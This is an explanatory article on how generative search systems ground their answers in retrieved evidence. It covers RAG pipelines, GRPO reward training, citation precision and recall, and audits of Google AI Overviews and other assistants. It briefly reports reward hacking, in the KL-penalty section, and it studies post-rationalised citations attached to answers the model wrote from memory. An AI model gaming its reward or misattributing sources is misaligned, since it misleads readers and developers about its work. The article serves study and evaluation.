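# Grounding Generative Search Answers in Retrieved Evidence When Retrieval Is Noisy

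## How a generative search system produces and learns to produce answers

Generative search is web search in which the service writes an answer to the query, usually with citations, instead of only listing pages that might contain one. A large language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the ordinary results and, by Google's count, reach more than two billion people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. ChatGPT's search mode and the AI search on the Chinese social platform RedNote work in broadly the same way.

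Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this approach in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of about 100 words, then gave the best matches to a language model along with the question. Google also uses the term "retrieval-augmented generation", or "grounding", when it explains its AI search features to website owners.

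### From the query to the cited answer

In January 2026, the question "When can I listen to the song 'Skibidi' for free?" appeared in RedNote's search traffic. The song, by JJ Lin and Jackie Chan, had premiered on radio on 27 August 2025. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RedNote's system, SearchLLM, and prints one good and one bad answer to this question. The question is ordinary, but answering it involves most of the points at which a generative search system can go wrong.

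The system first has to work out what to look for. SearchLLM writes a plan that breaks the request into facets and specifies what evidence each facet needs. For the song, a plan might have two facets: whether the song is out yet, and which services play it without a fee. Similarly, when ChatGPT works with outside search providers, it typically rewrites the user's query into one or more targeted queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Mistakes at this step are easy to miss because the system can still find good pages. If it takes the song query as a request for a premiere date, those pages will be about the wrong thing.

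Retrieval comes next, and this is where bad documents get in. The retriever that Lewis and colleagues used turns the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's. This score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true or still current. For example, a premiere announcement from August 2025 matches the song query very well. SearchLLM draws its candidates from notes on the platform, the web and real-time tools, so its pool is much more mixed than Wikipedia.

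Ranking orders the candidates, and selection cuts them down to what the writer will read. Google's AI features rely on its core ranking systems to find pages, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the first page of results for the same query. AI Overviews evidently have some selection process of their own. In SearchLLM, the language model selects a small set of documents that are relevant, do not repeat each other and together cover the plan. Good selection would remove the stale announcement, but mistakes can discard the only current page, or keep a passage from a sound page without the line that gave the date.

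The model then writes the answer. RedNote's baseline model answered that the song "will premiere" on 27 August 2025, which was already five months in the past, and recommended radio stations to tune in to. It cited two documents that may well have been accurate when they appeared, and it may have copied them faithfully, but it failed to compare their date with today's. SearchLLM answered that the song was already out and listed video sites and music apps.

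A sound document can also be misread at this step. Another RedNote user asked why the leaves of a succulent had tumour-like bumps. Both models diagnosed anthracnose, which is a fungal disease. SearchLLM described it as fungal and recommended fungicides; the baseline described it as bacterial and recommended antibiotics, which do nothing against a fungus. Both cited Document 2. It can hardly support both answers, but Wu and colleagues do not reproduce its text, so the error has at least two possible explanations: the baseline misread the document, or it got "bacteria" from somewhere else and put the citation on afterwards. (These are cases that the developers chose to show off their system. They illustrate kinds of failure and carry no information about how often each occurs.)

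The last step is citation, which links claims to documents. Even when the earlier steps have gone well, the system can cite a page that doesn't contain the claim. OpenAI warns users that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the source and check.

Xu and colleagues split the overviews they had collected into 98,020 atomic claims (single factual statements that can be checked separately) and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% conflicted with the cited page. For another 7.0%, the text that the researchers could retrieve from the page did not address the claim, though some of these cases may reflect gaps in their copy of the page. The credibility of a source was largely independent of the fidelity of the claims that cited it. If bad pages caused most unsupported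 claims, the two should be correlated, so a search company that fixed its sources would still need to fix how its model writes answers from them.

### What the writer already knows

The language model that writes the answer can draw on facts it learned from huge amounts of training text, as well as on the retrieved documents. These facts are stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Lewis and colleagues called this store parametric memory (here, "model memory") and distinguished it from the document index, which they called non-parametric memory. They designed their system to combine the two because people can inspect the index and replace it when the world changes, which they cannot easily do with parameters.

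Their results show how much the writer can rely on memory. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. A system that could only copy spans from documents would have scored zero in these cases. In another test, the model had to write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. The retrieved documents seemed to influence the first word of each book title but not the rest, suggesting that the model needed them only to start a title and could finish it from memory. When the researchers gave the same kind of model the words "The Sun" without any documents, it completed the title "The Sun Also Rises".

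That 11.8% helps if the goal is a correct answer, but it makes the answer harder for readers to trace to its sources, because a sentence from memory has the same fluency and tone as one from a document and can also carry a citation. In the succulent case, even an attentive reader comparing the two answers side by side could not have told where "bacteria" came from. Memory also becomes outdated, since it stops at the date of the training data.

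### Learning from examples, then from rewards

Developers teach a model to write search answers in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect queries with their retrieved documents and a good answer to each, then adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each next token of the good answer. The model learns by imitation, which limits how good it can become. A tutorial from PyTorch, the machine-learning software project, compares it to a chess program that learns only to copy Magnus Carlsen's moves and so cannot play better than he does. A more practical limit is that the model trains only on good answers, so it gets no feedback on its own bad habits. RedNote's baseline, the one with the premiere in the past, had completed only this stage.

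The second stage is reinforcement learning. In an article for O'Reilly, Sharon Zhou describes this as the model trying things and receiving feedback on which attempts were better or worse. For each query, the model writes some answers of its own. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring text more probable.

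Wu and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Any such algorithm needs a baseline to judge a reward against, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard query and poor on an easy one. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate it. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of answers to the same query and uses their average. If the group has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is

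$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the song query and they receive the (invented) rewards below. The mean reward is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean sum to 0.25. Dividing by four gives 0.0625, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.25.

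| Answer | Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song is out; names free services; documents support every claim | 0.85 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| Song is out; names free services; one claim lacks support | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Song is out; names no free service | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Wait for the premiere in August 2025 | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

Training now makes the first answer much more probable and the last much less probable, while the other two barely change. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer, so the unsupported claim in the second answer gets the same +0.2 as the sound sentences around it. This makes the model very slightly more likely to repeat the claim. The model learns to avoid such claims only over many samples, as answers that contain them tend to score below otherwise similar ones.

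The advantages are also purely relative. Divide all four rewards by five, so that the best answer earns a miserable 0.17, and the advantages come out exactly the same. The best of four bad answers gets as strong a push as the best of four good ones. And if all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the query teaches nothing, which *RePO* (2025) notes is common when a task is much too easy or much too hard. (The formula would then divide zero by zero. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which writes out the same standard deviation as the example above, adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

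Two brakes keep the model from changing too fast or too far. GRPO compares the probability of each token under the current parameters with its probability under the parameters that generated the answer, and clips the ratio, so that one batch of answers has only a limited effect. The other brake is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. It is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *DeepSeekMath* the penalty for each token is

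$$\rho - \log \rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{probability under the reference model}}{\text{probability under the current model}}$$

times a fixed coefficient. If the two models agree, $\rho$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the current model gives it 0.2, the expression comes to about 0.31; at 0.02 it comes to about 16. Small changes are cheap, in other words, and producing text that the starting model would have found very different in its probabilities is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 with 64 answers per question, Wu and colleagues 0.01 with 16.

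Developers use the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want. A model trained hard enough to raise the reward may find ways to do so without improving its answers, which is known as reward hacking, and the resulting text is often very different from what the starting model would write. The penalty discourages all departures from the starting model, including useful ones. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations now remove the penalty by setting its coefficient to zero. That paper deals with tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the result, and the case for keeping the penalty looks stronger where the reward depends on judgement.

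Developers mostly score search answers with an LLM judge, a language model that receives the query, the documents, the answer and a stated criterion (such as whether the evidence supports each claim) and returns a score. They use a judge because no program can compare a paragraph about a sick succulent with an answer key, and people cannot read the millions of answers that a training run produces. Wu and colleagues score format and length with fixed rules and nearly everything else with judges that run on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Judging used 16 of their 18 machines, more than training did.

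Judges make errors, so people have to calibrate them. At RedNote, one group of annotators scores answers from the query and the text alone. Another group also sees the judge's reasoning and the evidence it cites, which helps with subtle errors but may lead people to trust a confident explanation. Senior experts decide where the two groups disagree. Before a new version of a judge replaces the old one, it must do at least as well on a fixed test set and run stably alongside the live system.

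Developers of a generative search system therefore face two problems. First, they have to keep answers supported when the retrieved documents are unreliable and the model writing them can misread good evidence, repeat bad evidence and fill gaps from memory without any visible sign. Second, they want answers to be factually supported, safe and useful, but GRPO accepts only one number for each answer, so they have to combine these goals into a single reward.

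## Supported, correct and well cited: three different properties of an answer

A claim in a search answer is supported (or grounded) if the retrieved documents state or entail it. It is correct if it is true, and well cited if the page linked to it supports it. People often call all three "accuracy", which causes confusion because a claim can easily be supported but false, or true but unsupported.

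The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a real error that helps to separate these three properties. Google's overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but the right year is 1986. The overview had drawn on conflicting information from a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page. The short answer below reuses that error, but the rest of the answer and the two retrieved pages are invented. Page 1, a travel blog, says the museum is in Kingston and opened in 1987. Page 2, from a tour operator, says the museum occupies Marley's former home.

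| Claim in the answer | Page cited | Correct? | Does a retrieved page support it? | Does the cited page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is in Kingston | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1987 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| It occupies Marley's former home | 1 | Yes | Yes, page 2 | No |
| Marley died in 1981 | None | Yes | No | No citation |

The opening year is supported but false. A model that repeats it from page 1 is correctly grounded, so no check against the documents will catch the error. The year of Marley's death is true but unsupported. It presumably came from the model's memory, and the reader has no source to check it against. The claim about the former home is true and supported by the retrieved evidence, but its citation links to the wrong page. A reader who follows the link will find no support for the claim and may well conclude that the system made it up.

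### Citation precision and citation recall

Auditors usually describe citation quality with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a citation supporting them. A convenient way to compute both comes from Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, a Salesforce-led audit of AI search products, which records citations in one matrix and factual support in another. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if claim $i$ cites page $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if page $j$ supports claim $i$ and 0 otherwise. For an answer with $n$ claims,

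$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, C_{ij}F_{ij}$$

The museum answer has three citations. Those for Kingston and for the opening year hold up and the one for the former home doesn't, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. It has four claims, of which two have a citation that supports them, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. (This simple version gives no credit where two pages establish a claim only when read together. An auditor who wants to allow for that has to judge the citations of a claim jointly.)

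The false opening year counts in the answer's favour on both precision and recall. If the model deleted the two true claims about the home and the death, both scores would rise to 100%, even though half of the remaining claims would be false. Neither score was meant to measure truth, but this is easy to forget when a product advertises "verified citations".

An answer can also have high citation precision but no citation for the claim the user asked about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer to a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer has two citations on the word "novel" and three on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", which is what the user wanted to know. Even if all five citations are accurate, they are of no use to the reader.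 The missing citation lowers recall only if the auditor counts "three months" as a separate claim, so both measures depend on how the auditor divides the answer into claims and decides which of them need evidence.

The idea behind these measures predates AI search products. In 2021, researchers at Google proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources. A claim passes if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, ..." followed by the claim. People could therefore judge support without knowing whether the claim was true. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) then used human judges to measure citation recall and precision in four such products.

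| Product, 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

Averaged over the four services, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Bing Chat's citations were the most reliable by a wide margin, but two of the other services supported more of their statements. Nearly nine in ten of YouChat's statements lacked adequate support. These figures are too old to be much of a guide to current products, but they show why auditors report both numbers, since a service can get good precision by citing only what is easy to cite.

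### Citations added after the fact

The table above cannot show another hard case. The model could have learned in training that the museum is in Kingston, written the sentence without using the retrieved pages, and then looked for a page to cite. The claim is correct, page 1 supports it, and it counts as a success for both precision and recall, but the citation wrongly implies that the sentence was based on page 1.

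Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Their example is a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One document says that Berlin is the capital and another says that it has the best night-life. If the model cites the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs in it, a reader can spot the mistake. If it cites the document about the capital, nobody can tell from the answer whether it used that document or merely found it afterwards. They therefore define a stricter property, citation faithfulness. A citation of document $a$ for statement $s$ is faithful if

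- $a$ is among the documents the model retrieved,
- $a$ supports $s$, and
- $a$ had a causal effect on the model's writing $s$.

Ordinary citation checks test only the second condition. Testing the third requires an experiment on the model. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a controlled version of one that Wallat and colleagues had devised. They gave a model a question and five passages and had it end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences into a passage that it had not cited for that sentence, left the passage that supported the sentence in place, and ran the model again. If the model cites by meaning, its citation should not change.

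In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed practically the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary instead.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Its citations followed the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions answered from web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which goes slightly beyond what the test can show. The test measures how often matching words can move a citation. The true rate of post-rationalisation in ordinary use could be lower, because ordinary web pages haven't had words from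 the answer pasted into them, or higher, because a citation that doesn't move may still belong to a sentence written from memory.

Wallat and colleagues reported a much higher figure, up to 57% of citations, but for a different and far larger model, and Khan and Bhuyan give good reasons to treat it with caution. The original test counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, but those words reappear in 60–74% of answers even when nothing is planted, because the model chose them in the first place. The test also lacked a control run without the planted words. To show how misleading this can be, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because of how these cases were selected, 100% of the answers had cited the passage before the words were planted. Between 79% and 90% cited it afterwards, which would look damning without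 that baseline.

If the linked page supports a claim, it hardly matters for that claim whether the system actually used the page, because the reader can click and confirm it. It matters more for the claims the reader doesn't check. People reasonably take a few good citations as a sign that the system works from its sources, but a system that answers from memory and cites pages with matching words will produce good citations where its memory happens to be right and misleading ones where it isn't. A faithful system would also change its answer when the source changed.

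Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to reduce post-rationalising. Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other groups had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

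### Checking Google's AI Overviews claim by claim

Most answers mix supported and unsupported statements, so auditors check each atomic claim against the sources instead of judging the answer as a whole. The largest such audit, by Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, examined Google's AI Overviews. It found that 11% of claims were unsupported, but that figure depends on choices made at every stage of the audit.

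Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers collected trending searches in 19 topic categories from Google Trends each day and typed them into Google using a browser with no history. The 55,393 queries produced 7,583 overviews, with a median of eight cited pages each. They downloaded the text of those pages, except those on social media. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then broke each overview into claims that make sense when read alone. For example, an overview about the 2026 NFL draft became 13 claims, including one that the draft lasts three days and one giving the date and starting time of its first round. Eighty overviews contained no checkable claim and twelve cited only social media, which left 7,491 overviews and 98,020 claims.

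The same model then received the claims from each overview, together with the full text of every page the overview cited, and gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4,271 | 4.4% |
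| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023, another 2024) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are on AXS (the pages name other sellers) | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count Clear and Vague as supported and the other three labels as unsupported, which gives 89.0% and 11.0%. Other groupings are defensible. The Oscars claim applies last year's finishing time to this year, which a strict reader would not call support. If only Clear claims count as supported, the unsupported share rises to 15.4%. If claims that one cited page backs and another contradicts also count as supported, the unsupported share falls to 9.6%. None of the five labels indicates whether a claim is true, so the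 name "Incorrect" is a bit unfortunate. It means that a claim conflicts with a cited page, which could itself be wrong.

The unsupported claims are spread unevenly. In the median overview, 93.3% of claims were supported, and 41.9% of overviews had no unsupported claims. But in 205 overviews fewer than half the claims were supported, and in 64 none were.

**How far to trust the checker.** Two annotators, both graduate students and one of them the first author, checked every claim that the model had extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the draft example, the overview lists four television channels, but the extracted claims leave out ESPN. If the missed facts are better or worse supported than the rest, the 11% is off by an unknown amount.

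The annotators also judged 100 of the labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. Accuracy is 95.6% when each label is weighted by how common it is. In both disagreements, the model's label was too favorable. Only 20 of the judged labels were Clear, which is a small sample for a label that covers 84.6% of all claims. For every 1% of Clear labels that should have been Omitted or Incorrect, the unsupported share would rise by more than 0.8 percentage points.

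Xu and colleagues excluded sites such as YouTube, Reddit, Facebook and TikTok because they make automated downloading difficult. This is a significant gap, because YouTube was the most frequently cited site. A claim that an overview correctly repeated from a video would be labelled Omitted. Of the 9,449 claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one excluded page. If the excluded pages supported all 5,658, which is an extremely generous assumption, the unsupported share would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

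Pages that change constantly cause a similar problem. In the Climate category, only 48.2% of claims passed, mostly because people were searching for the weather. Google showed the current temperature, but the researchers downloaded the forecast page hours or days later, when it showed a different one. With such queries excluded from three of the other 18 categories, pass rates in those 18 ranged from 85.9% to 94.8%, with Health the highest.

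For these reasons, the researchers caution in an article from the university's news service (WashU, 2026) that 11% should be read as an upper limit. That is fair for claims that no cited page supports, but not for bad citations. The checker compared each claim with all the cited pages together, so a claim passed if any of them supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different one. The claim about Marley's former home would have counted as Clear if the overview cited page 2 anywhere.

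**Credible sources and supported claims.** Xu and colleagues also rated the cited sites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news domains. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. The cited sites also scored higher on two other rating-based measures, though these share some inputs with the first. An independent measure based on links between news sites showed no clear difference. As noted earlier, however, a site's credibility had little relation to whether it supported the claims that cited it.

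A credibility rating is a guess about whether a page is correct, while support depends on how the model uses the page. Better sources make a supported claim more likely to be true, but they don't prevent the model from changing "flyby" in a source to "orbits" in the overview.

### Why Oumi's figures look so much worse

In 2026 the New York Times published an analysis that seemed to show Google's overviews doing far worse. It had asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test them with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the overviews used Google's Gemini 2 model, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

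Taken at face value, Google's answers became both more reliable and harder to check. Oumi found that with Gemini 3, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. The remaining correct answers are mostly the "true but unsupported" case from the museum example. But "correct" refers only to the fact asked for, while "fully supported" covers every claim in the overview, so an answer can count as correct but unsupported because of an extra detail, which may itself be false.

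Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the analysis had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions are unlike what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version of the test, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. The objection about wrong answers matters for the accuracy figures (85% and 91%) but very little for those on support, since checking a claim against a linked page needs no answer key. The objection about unusual questions is stronger because, as The Decoder points out, the questions are deliberately tricky, and at least one AI model had answered each one incorrectly before it was included.

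Oumi acknowledges a further weakness. Many of Google's links jump to a particular passage on a page. Oumi used only queries whose links were all of this kind, and gave its checker only those passages. If Gemini took a fact from elsewhere on the page, the checker would label it unsupported. The table compares the two studies.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trending searches, over half of them about sports | Tricky factual questions |
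| Evidence the checker read | Full text of the cited pages, without social media | The linked passages only |
| Checker for support | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++, its own model |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 58% | 56% of the correct ones |

Much of the apparent contradiction between 11% and 56% arises because the first is a share of claims and the second a share of answers, and an answer with more claims has more chances to fail. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of support, an overview with 12 claims, the median in the Washington University audit, would be fully supported only $0.89^{12} \approx 25\%$ of the time. The actual share was higher, at 41.9%, because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews. The other 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

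The two studies' results are close for answers but differ for claims, at 11% and 33%. The closeness is probably a coincidence. At 33%, fewer than one overview in a hundred would be fully supported if the overviews were the same length and their claims failed independently, so the answers to SimpleQA questions must be shorter or their failures much more clustered. The difference in claims could come from harder questions, from reading passages instead of pages, or from a stricter checker. Measuring how much each contributes would require running both checkers on the same overviews. The restriction to linked passages looks like the most obvious candidate, but that is only a guess.

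The checkers' reliability is a concern for both. The New York Times article, which The Indian Express republished, notes that an AI system used to check another can also make mistakes. Oumi checked its model by hand on a sample of 25 accurate overviews and found hardly any errors, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

The rise from 37% to 56% is harder to dismiss than either figure alone, because both rounds used the same method. Oumi suspects that newer "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, may hallucinate more. The rise could instead come from Gemini 3 writing longer overviews, since a longer overview is more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim even if each claim is as well supported as before. Google may also have changed how it picks the passages to link to.

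### Audits that cover several products

The European Broadcasting Union and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) used journalists instead of a language model to judge the answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of responses, compared with 20% for accuracy.

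| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Any significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

"Sourcing problem" here covers claims that the cited page doesn't support, answers with no sources, and references too vague to follow up. The questions also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made the assistants more likely to credit a broadcaster with things it hadn't said. So the 31% can't be compared directly with the 11% or the 33% for Google's overviews.

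When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper. The video contained none of the information. The programme was satire and was not meant as a factual account, so correcting the link would have improved the citation but not the answer.

In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in the later one. The assistants did worst on fast-moving or disputed news. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish replication found similar results.

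The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested citation almost in isolation in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results, so the task was easy by the standards of search. Across 1,600 queries, the tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and some invented links. The paid versions made confident errors more often than the free ones, and a licensing deal with a publisher did not guarantee that a tool would cite it properly.

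The tools also cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. These citations satisfy the definition of precision above, since a copy supports the claim as well as the original does. They are still a failure for the publisher, and can be for the reader, who no longer sees who is responsible for the story. News organisations tend to count them as errors in their audits, while computer scientists tend not to.

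Venkit and colleagues derived eight measures from failures that users had reported and used them to evaluate generative search engines and "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The deep research modes were less overconfident and could be thorough in citing, but large shares of their statements had no support. They also remained highly one-sided on questions that people debate. Checking claims individually would not reveal this, because an answer can represent its sources faithfully in every sentence and still leave out the other side of the argument.

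## What makes retrieved documents unreliable, and how much harm each kind does

A model that follows its sources faithfully repeats their mistakes. Researchers call bad retrieved documents "noise", but the effects of these documents vary widely. A page on an unrelated subject is usually harmless, while a single persuasive page of bad medical advice can make the model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right.

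The table separates six kinds of noise by what is wrong with the document. Relevance ranking here means any method that orders pages by how well they match the question.

| Kind | What is wrong | Does relevance ranking catch it? | What a faithful reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The page has nothing to do with the question | Usually | Nothing, though the page takes up room |
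| Distractor | The page is on the right topic but lacks the answer | Rarely, since the resemblance is what earns its rank | That the answer to a neighbouring question answers this one |
| Outdated | The page was true when it appeared and no longer is | No | That the song has yet to premiere |
| In conflict | Another retrieved page contradicts it | No, since ranking usually scores each page separately | That this page settles the matter |
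| False | The page contains an untrue statement | No | That the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 |
| Written to mislead | The page is false and its author made it look credible | No, and ranking may even favour it | Whatever the author intended |

Relevance ranking mainly helps with the first kind, because matching the question well is not evidence that a page is true. Most of these faults also depend on more than the page itself. Irrelevance depends on the question, staleness on when it is asked, and conflict on which other pages the retriever found.

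An outdated page can mislead a model even when it has no other flaw. The "Skibidi" announcement that misled RedNote's baseline model was accurate, specific and exactly on topic. The only problem was that the user asked five months after the premiere.

In the answers that Wu and colleagues print, the baseline cites Documents 3 and 4 for the premiere. It also cites Documents 1, 2 and 6, and SearchLLM cites the same numbers for the video sites and music apps that already had the song. If the numbers refer to the same pages in both answers, the baseline had current evidence in its context but used it only for side remarks, such as that people often upload recordings later.

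In 2024, Chen and colleagues put several of these problems into one test, the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), which researchers still use. It covers four abilities:

- noise robustness: finding the answer when some of the documents don't contain it
- negative rejection: declining to answer when the documents don't help and the model doesn't know
- information integration: combining facts from several documents
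- counterfactual robustness: noticing false statements in the documents and disregarding them

RGB has no separate test for outdated pages or for honest disagreement between good ones.

### Random text and near misses

The simplest way to corrupt a retrieved set is to swap some of its passages for random ones. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on FLAN-T5-base, a small and rather old language model, using 500 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Each retrieved passage had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced. In other runs, Muthyam left the passages unchanged and varied how many the retriever returned.

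Exact match in the table is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. The last column, which is not in the original, is exact match divided by the share of cases in which the answer text reached the model.

| Condition | Answer text reached the model | Exact match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random replacement | 67.2% | 42.1% | 0.63 |
| 20% random replacement | 60.4% | 37.3% | 0.62 |
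| 30% random replacement | 54.1% | 33.9% | 0.63 |
| 2 passages, no replacement | 69.9% | 45.5% | 0.65 |
| 3 passages, no replacement | 74.9% | 48.1% | 0.64 |
| 4 passages, no replacement | 77.8% | 40.8% | 0.52 |
| 5 passages, no replacement | 79.6% | 36.7% | 0.46 |

(The replacement runs and the others average over different configurations, so they are not directly comparable.)

Accuracy falls steadily as the amount of random text rises, and it falls about as fast as the answer disappears from the context. The random passages therefore seem to have lowered accuracy mainly by replacing good ones, and very little by distracting the model.

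In the runs without replacement, going from three passages to five made the answer more likely to reach the model, but exact match fell by more than 11 percentage points. The extra passages ranked lower, so many were presumably distractors. Muthyam suggests that they diluted the model's attention or competed with the answer.

Muthyam also mentions truncation, which fits the detailed results better than distraction does. The prompt put the question after the passages, and the software cut off input beyond 512 tokens, so a full context could have pushed out part of the question. With passages of 140 tokens, exact match rose from 26.0% to 45.4% when the retriever returned five passages instead of four, and a fifth passage should not make a model less distracted. The experiment shows that better retrieval can come with worse answers in one pipeline, but it is weak evidence about why.

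Length limits also seem to play a large part in the best-known claim in this area, that random text helps. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues found, as expected, that passages resembling the question but lacking the answer lowered accuracy. But adding random passages to four retrieved ones raised accuracy by up to 0.07, or 35%, which implies that it started at only about 0.20. The gain persisted when the random text came from Reddit instead of Wikipedia, and even when it was nonsense sentences.

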